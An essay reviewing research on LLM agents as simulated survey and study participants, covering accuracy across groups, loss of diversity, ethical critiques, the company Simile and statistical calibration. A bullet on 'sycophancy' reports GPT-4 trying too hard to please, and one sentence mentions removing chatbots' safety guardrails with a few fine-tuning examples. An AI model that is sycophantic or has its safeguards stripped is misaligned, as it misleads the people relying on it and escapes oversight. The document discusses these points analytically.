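Base models are not much of a solution, though. By the same measure, they did better in only 11 of 21 comparisons than a program that spread its answers evenly over the four options. Developers also don't release base versions of their best models, so outside researchers can't check whether the pattern holds for those models.

Post-trained models did better when the researchers asked them what percentage of a group would choose each option. Claude Opus 4.6 was off by only about 14% of answers on average. A model can therefore estimate a spread of opinion fairly well and still fail to reproduce it when playing the members one at a time. Asking directly is the better method for someone who only wants the percentages, but it won't help a designer who needs a forum full of people arguing.

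Giving a model more details about a person doesn't reliably make its answers more accurate. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) had two small open models answer as real American respondents to the World Values Survey, using up to eight facts about each person, including age, education, income and religion. Across more than 70,000 answers, the models were not clearly more accurate overall with these facts than with no description, and in many cases they were less accurate. Accuracy barely changed on most questions, and much of the added error came from a few questions and some underrepresented groups. One of the models dates from 2023 and the other is very small, so the study is weak evidence of how the best current models would perform.

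The problem extends beyond surveys. In *FocusGen* (2026), a system turned preferences expressed by people and persona agents into visual designs. The agents' designs were consistently less varied than the people's. The gap was small for user interfaces and packaging, which largely follow convention, but large for logos, interiors and food, where personal taste matters more.

### Interviews instead of labels

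Bernstein's team answers these objections by replacing demographic labels with participants' own words. An interview agent's prompt includes whatever the participant chose to say about race, faith or politics, so the model doesn't have to guess as much from a category. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest interview transcripts as an alternative to demographic labels.

The 2024 version of the study of 1,052 Americans offered evidence that agents based on interviews instead of demographics are more equally accurate across groups. On the General Social Survey, using interviews reduced the accuracy gap between the best-predicted and worst-predicted groups from 12.35 to 7.85 points across political ideologies, and from 3.33 to 2.08 points across races.

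That result did not hold when Park and colleagues rebuilt the agents with Claude Opus 5.5 for the study's latest revision, retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. The ideology gap was 7.9 points for agents built from demographics and 6.9 for agents built from interviews, a difference that could be due to chance. The racial gap was 1.8 points larger with interviews than with demographics. Survey answers did reduce the ideology gap, to 4.5 points when used alone and 5.2 when combined with interviews. People of different ideologies also differ by 5.2 points in how consistently they repeat their own answers, so there may be little of the gap left to remove.

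Even if the accuracy gap between groups were zero, the agents might not preserve variety. Suppose that liberals split 60 to 40 in favour of a policy and conservatives split 60 to 40 against it. Agents that predict support from every liberal and opposition from every conservative would be right 60% of the time in both groups. But they would show no disagreement within either group, and the difference in support between the groups would grow from 20 points to 100.

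The agents built from demographics matched 60.4% of people's answers to the General Social Survey, only slightly more than the 59.3% that would have matched if every agent had given the sample's most common answer to each question. On three questions, including one about how happy they were, all 1,052 agents gave the same answer.

The revision directly tests how varied the agents are. The table shows the spread of the agents' GSS answers as a share of the participants' spread. It also shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly the agents' attitudes are associated with their political ideology.

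| What the agent knows | Spread of answers | Link between attitudes and ideology |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Survey answers | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Interview | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| (The participants themselves) | 1.00 | 0.26 |

Interviews recover roughly half of the missing spread. Some of the remaining loss may come from trying to predict each person's answers accurately, rather than from a fault of LLMs. Park and colleagues also trained an ordinary statistical model to predict the same answers, and its predictions had a spread of 0.85, almost the same as the interview agents'. Any method that makes one best guess per person tends to lose unusual answers, as the 60 to 40 example shows.

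These figures cover the whole sample, but Wang and colleagues' objection is about variety within groups. The two columns together suggest that even more variety is lost within groups. If the agents' answers vary less overall, and ideology accounts for more of the remaining variation, then agents who share an ideology must differ less than the first column implies. By a rough calculation from these averages, the spread among agents of similar ideology is about 0.79 of the real figure for interview agents and 0.60 for demographic agents. A proper test would measure the spread within each group directly.

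The older GPT-4o agents score better on spread, at 0.93 with interviews and 0.94 with demographics alone, partly because their answers are noisier. When asked the same GSS questions twice, GPT-4o interview agents repeated 79% of their answers, while Opus 5.5 agents repeated 96%. Random variation in answers makes a simulated population look more diverse without making any agent more like the person it simulates, so a realistic spread does not prove that the individual agents are accurate.

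Park and colleagues also checked whether agents more closely resemble the person they simulate or that person's demographic type. Interview agents matched the demographic agents' answers slightly more often than the participants' answers, 72% against 69%. Only agents with both interviews and survey answers matched the participants more often, 73% against 69%. Giving an agent a lot of detail about a person therefore doesn't guarantee that it will resemble that person more than their demographic type. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study of digital twins in which the twins varied less than people on 154 of 164 outcomes.

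The agents also tend to show differences between groups that people don't. The team divided the participants in six ways, such as by party or education, and compared the effects of the five experiments across each division. People showed a clear difference in 2 of the 30 comparisons, about as many as chance would produce. Interview agents showed a clear difference in 10 comparisons, including 8 where people did not. Some of those 8 may be real differences that the human sample was too small to detect, but a policymaker using the agents to decide whom to target would have no way to tell.

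The study records every participant as male or female, so it cannot show whether interviews prevent the misportrayal of non-binary people, one of the groups Wang and colleagues worry about most. Its main test is also multiple-choice, so it may miss problems like the remark about not seeing the crowds at the border, which appeared in free text.

Training a model on human answers may make simulated groups resemble real ones more closely than prompting does. Park and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on some participants' answers and tested it on others. This is close to the kind of training that Wang and colleagues excluded from their claim, since it links answers to facts about the people who gave them. When the model received only demographics, the spread of its GSS answers was 0.71, about the same as with prompting (0.70). When it received interviews and survey answers, the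 spread rose to 0.90, and the link between attitudes and ideology fell to 0.32. But the model had been trained on other people's answers to the same questions it was predicting, and a researcher with a new question would first have to collect such answers.

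## Whether simulations may replace human participants

Training a model on human answers still requires people to give them, but researchers can prompt an existing model without collecting new answers. They could therefore, in principle, run some studies with no participants. *Position*, the 2025 paper in which Bernstein and his co-authors argue for simulation as a research method, discusses how far researchers should go in replacing participants.

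The paper draws on 53 studies that compared LLM output with specific human datasets. Its co-authors could not search for these systematically, because the work is scattered across disciplines under different names, but they think they found most of it. They point out that human data have serious faults too. People who volunteer for studies differ from people who don't, respondents adjust their answers to look good, and some paid online workers now have an LLM do the task. Good samples also cost more than many researchers can afford, whereas in 2024 simulating the data for most experiments would have cost tens of dollars.

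### Five challenges

The co-authors sort the problems with simulations into five challenges:

- Diversity: simulated people vary too little. In one game, each player names a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 20 more for naming exactly one less than the opponent. LLMs nearly always choose 19 or 20, while people's choices vary widely around a median of 17.
- Bias: the simulation gets particular groups systematically wrong. This differs from social bias, and removing social bias can make a simulation worse. If a model trained to avoid stereotypes produces equal numbers of male and female chief executives, it will misrepresent the Fortune 500, where about 90% are men.
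- Sycophancy: the model tries too hard to please. GPT-4 trusts other players more than people do in trust games, and it becomes more trusting when the prompt says that it needs to trust the other player. People don't respond that way to so crude an instruction.
- Alienness: the model gets humanlike results by unhumanlike means. On personality tests, LLMs reproduce the broad patterns but do worse on individual questions, and their traits are much more strongly correlated with each other than people's are.
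- Generalization: accuracy falls in unfamiliar territory. LLMs were poor at predicting what people would pay for toothpaste in unusual flavours, even after training on survey data about ordinary ones.

They call all five tractable, mainly because most studies have tried only a few of the available remedies. For the first two, they recommend giving the model richer information about each person. For sycophancy, they suggest asking the model to forecast a person's answer as an expert would, instead of role-playing the person. Researchers could also retrain a model to undo some of its training as an assistant. This may take few training examples, since other researchers have removed chatbots' safety guardrails with 100 or fewer.

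The paper's claim that the challenges are tractable has less support for alienness and generalization, which it treats as more fundamental, and for these two the claim is closer to a prediction than a finding. The paper recommends developing better theories of how LLMs work and testing again as models improve. GPT-3 gives some grounds for optimism. Its training data ended in October 2019, yet it reproduced the later split between American liberals and conservatives over masks and vaccine mandates. But better models don't automatically make better simulations. In the latest revision of the study of 1,052 Americans, agents built on the newer Claude Opus 5.5 varied less than the older GPT-4o agents.

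### From pilots to complete studies

*Position* recommends using simulations now for pilot studies, which look for problems before the main study, and for exploratory studies, which generate ideas. A mistake at these stages does little harm, because the study that follows will use human participants. This argument is convincing for finding a confusing question or an overlooked hypothesis, but less so for estimating effect sizes, which the paper also lists as a purpose of pilots, since Park and colleagues' agents exaggerated one effect about eightfold.

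More ambitious uses include replicating a human study and checking whether its result would hold with different methods. The hardest use is running a complete study with no human participants. The paper divides these studies into "human-possible" ones, which a student or a researcher in a poor country might simulate because they lack the money to recruit people, and "human-impossible" ones, such as a trial of a large-scale government policy. Bernstein has wanted to simulate the second kind since his early work.

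Researchers can't directly check a simulated study that would be impossible to run with people, so the co-authors suggest checking its parts with smaller human studies. That would help, but it can miss what happens when the parts interact. In the case of a bank run, one of their examples, an experiment can test how one depositor reacts to a rumour, but not whether thousands of depositors watching each other would empty the bank. The paper mostly considers people simulated in isolation, on the reasonable grounds that a simulated crowd will probably fail if its members are simulated inaccurately.

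A complete study should also reveal something that researchers could not have guessed. In the test of 70 experiments, ordinary people's guesses correlated with the real effects at 0.84, close to GPT-4's 0.91. The co-authors note that nobody reported how GPT-4 did on the results people found hard to predict, which matter most for discovery. They encourage researchers to publicly register simulated predictions and expert forecasts before collecting the human data, which would be a good and inexpensive test.

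### What participants do besides supply data

Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* that replacing participants would still be wrong in important ways even if all five challenges were solved. They reviewed thirteen papers and three commercial products that used or proposed LLMs in roles normally filled by participants. Ten were in favour, five were mixed and one was critical. One of the mixed ones, by Park and co-authors, is apparently *Social Simulacra*. Of the sixteen, fourteen cited speed or scale as a benefit, eight lower costs, eight more diverse data, and six protecting participants from harm.

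Agnew and colleagues take these aims seriously, and they accept that better models may overcome practical obstacles such as invented facts and missing minority opinions. Their deeper objection is that replacing participants undermines values that participation serves, including representation and inclusion. Representation means that a project responds to the interests of the people it affects, including when their views change. Inclusion means that those people have some power over the project. Participants can withhold data, complain, leave, or report misconduct to a regulator or a newspaper. An LLM standing in for them does none of this, so the developers gain control. The loss is worst when the simulated people belong to groups that researchers have long excluded, because the simulation appears to include them without giving them any say.

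How much this objection matters depends on the study. People who answer a multiple-choice survey already have little power over it, and Agnew and colleagues acknowledge that much so-called participation is shallow. But the objection is strong in public policy and in the design of online communities, where Bernstein's work began. A forum's future members and the people subject to a law have a claim to be heard, even if someone else could predict what they would say.

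The third value is understanding. When a participant rates a website 2 out of 7, the researcher interprets the rating partly by imagining being in the participant's place. Agnew and colleagues give the example of an alien that wanders into the laboratory and nudges the mouse until it registers a 2. The researcher would have no reason to think this rating expressed a preference. LLMs are less foreign than the alien because they learn from human writing, but Agnew and colleagues doubt that a researcher can imagine being in an LLM's place.

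This argument is less decisive than the one about power. As Agnew and colleagues note, physicists study particles without being able to trade places with them. If a simulation repeatedly predicts what people do, a researcher can use its predictions without knowing what, if anything, lies behind them. Not knowing becomes a problem when the researcher wants to explain the behaviour or moves to a case where nobody has checked the predictions. This problem is close to that of alienness, which better evidence could reduce.

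### Producing more and understanding less

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) consider what happens to a research field when many of its members adopt the same tool. They compare this to planting a single crop, which is efficient but more vulnerable to disease. They also describe four roles that scientists imagine for AI. One of these, the "Surrogate", supplies data in place of people or other things that are hard to measure.

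They argue that researchers tend to use cheap and fast methods, and then to ask the questions those methods can answer. When online studies became popular in social science, for instance, questionnaires became more common than measures of behaviour, because questionnaires are easy to put online. Surrogates could similarly steer researchers towards questions whose answers a machine can easily produce and count. Researchers might then mistake the hypotheses they can test with AI for all the hypotheses worth testing, which Messeri and Crockett call an illusion of exploratory breadth. A related illusion is that a model can represent everyone's point of view, when it reflects its training data and its developers.

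They do not think better models will solve this, and more humanlike models might make it worse by inviting more trust. They do not reject AI in research. Their evidence is indirect. They cite experiments in which people who had searched the internet overestimated their own knowledge, but no study of social scientists who had switched to simulated participants. The paper warns of a possible problem but does not measure how often it occurs.

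The results from Bernstein's group give the warning some support. The agents predict survey answers fairly well, but it is uncertain how well they predict behaviour, so a field that relied on them would have a reason to run even more surveys. But cheap simulations could let more people do research, including those in poor countries whom *Position* aims to help. A wider range of researchers might think of questions that current researchers have missed, even if the tool limits how they can answer them.

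### Whether anyone proposes full replacement

In an appendix, *Position* replies that most of the ethical critics' objections are really about accuracy, and that the rest oppose "entirely turning to technological solutions", which its co-authors have not seen anyone propose. As evidence, they quote a software engineering paper that disclaims any wish to replace human subjects completely, and they expect that most simulation researchers would agree.

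The quoted words come from Agnew and colleagues, who used them to make a different point. They acknowledged that some communities might not want to take part in development, and wrote that a fair process would ask them instead of turning entirely to technology. They mainly object to using an LLM in a role that a participant would otherwise have filled, which can happen in one study even while thousands of others still recruit people. *Position* also attributes their objection to "problems such as diversity", but they class missing opinions as a practical obstacle and say that better models cannot remove the conflict with participation.

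The reply is probably right that hardly anyone wants to stop using human participants across social science. But a "human-possible" complete study replaces all of its own participants, and *Position* presents such studies as a welcome prospect. "Human-impossible" studies are easier to defend because they could never have been run with people, so they displace no one. Even then, a government that cannot try out a policy on people can still ask them what they think of it.

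### The company

Businesses already use simulated consumers from Simile, the company that grew out of this research, instead of running traditional market research. Dina reports that CVS Health, an American pharmacy chain, used 400,000 of them in autumn 2025 to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile claims accuracy of 85–99% and says it wants to model all eight billion people on earth.

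Simile's February 2026 statement, *The Simulation Company*, says the company is developing a model that predicts human behaviour "in any situation, at any scale". It says companies already use Simile's simulations to rehearse earnings calls, model the outcomes of lawsuits and "test policy changes", which may mean changes to their own policies rather than to laws. Even so, these claims go far beyond the pilots and exploratory studies that Bernstein and his co-authors considered simulations ready for in 2025. They are also in tension with the 2023 paper's warning that agents should never substitute for real human input.

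Simile also advertises insights from "hard to engage groups" on its home page. This clearly appeals to businesses, but Agnew and colleagues would see it as an example of the exclusion they describe, since it gives researchers less reason to reach the people who are hardest to reach. These may also be the people a model has the least information about.

Some customers describe a more modest use, close to a pilot study. A CVS executive quoted on the home page says that teams can test and refine ideas until they are ready for the real world, and Wealthfront's head of user research says that simulated customers help identify opportunities for ongoing research. The polling company Gallup, which supplies Simile with a nationally representative panel to base its agents on, is more cautious than Simile. Gallup is still evaluating where simulations work, and says that surveying real people remains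 the most appropriate method for official statistics and estimates about whole populations.

Bernstein co-founded Simile and stands to gain financially if businesses come to trust simulated respondents, though his Stanford page doesn't give the size of his stake. He has continued to advise his research group while on leave. His Stanford page also lists Park as Simile's chief executive. Toolradar's *Simile AI* reproduces a company description that names Bernstein as chief product officer and Percy Liang, another co-author of the agent studies, as chief scientist.

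This is a good reason to want tests by people with no stake in Simile, particularly of the company's 85–99% figure. It doesn't make the research wrong, and since the company's founding the team has published revisions that weakened some of its original claims, including the advantage of interviews over surveys.

### Using people to correct simulations

There is more agreement about using simulations alongside people. *Position* recommends them for pilots, and Wang and colleagues accept that LLMs may have a place in supplementing participants. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) argues that LLMs can complement participants but not replace them. Bernstein joined a panel at CHI 2025, the main conference on human-computer interaction, to debate the opportunities and challenges of using simulated data in the field's studies. *Position* lists diversity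 and bias as the concerns in the panel's proposal.

A 2026 proposal co-written by Aaron Shaw, one of the co-authors of the study of 1,052 Americans, goes further and uses human data to calibrate simulated data statistically. The idea is to measure the simulation's error on some real people and subtract it from the result for a larger simulated group. In its simplest form:

calibrated estimate = average of all agents + (average of the people asked − average of those people's agents)

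Suppose 70% of 10,000 agents support a policy. A researcher also asks 200 real people, and 60% of them support it, compared with 68% of the agents that simulate them. The agents overstate support by 8 points, so the researcher subtracts 8 points from 70% to get a calibrated estimate of 62%. The agents can be quite inaccurate without biasing this estimate, because the researcher uses the real answers to correct for their error.

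The agents add precision, and how much they add depends on how well they predict individuals. If their answers correlate with people's at ρ, and there are very many agents, the best version of the method makes an estimate from n people about as precise as one from n ÷ (1 − ρ²) people without agents. At a correlation of 0.7, 200 people would be equivalent to about 390. At 0.28, the correlation for predictions of working after 63 in the European retirement study, they would be equivalent to only about 217. A researcher would have to decide whether the equivalent of 17 extra respondents justified building the agents.

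Calibration also requires that the 200 people be a random sample of the population the researcher wants to describe, and that the agents have not seen their answers. The researcher must build the agents for these people in the same way as the others, and must ask people again for each new question, since the size of the error may change. Calibration can therefore reduce the number of participants a study needs, but it cannot help with a human-impossible study, which has no human results to calibrate against.

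### The people behind the agents

An agent based on a real person creates a further problem because it contains a long private interview and can answer questions in that person's name. Park and colleagues built several safeguards into the study of 1,052 Americans. Participants consented to the use of their interviews and have 25 years to withdraw their data. Outside researchers have fairly open access to combined answers on a fixed set of tasks, but need approval to ask individual agents new questions. The team also keeps audit logs of how researchers use the agents to detect misuse.

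The May 2025 policy brief recommends that policymakers and researchers work together on monitoring and consent, because agents hold sensitive data and can mimic individuals.

These rules are sensible, and withdrawal preserves one of the powers that Agnew and colleagues want participants to keep. But a participant who consents once cannot foresee every question people will ask the agent. In an interview, a person can refuse to talk about a marriage or an illness, whereas the agent may answer questions about either, and its answers may be false. Withdrawal also cannot undo a study that has already used the agent's answers.

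Agnew and colleagues suggest giving participants a continuing role, in which they help set a project's agenda and then check whether their substitutes represent them properly. This would be fairly simple to arrange for interview-based agents, since the researchers know whom each agent is supposed to represent. It is much harder with demographic prompting, because people whom a model imitates only as members of a group have not given consent and have no individual agents to withdraw.
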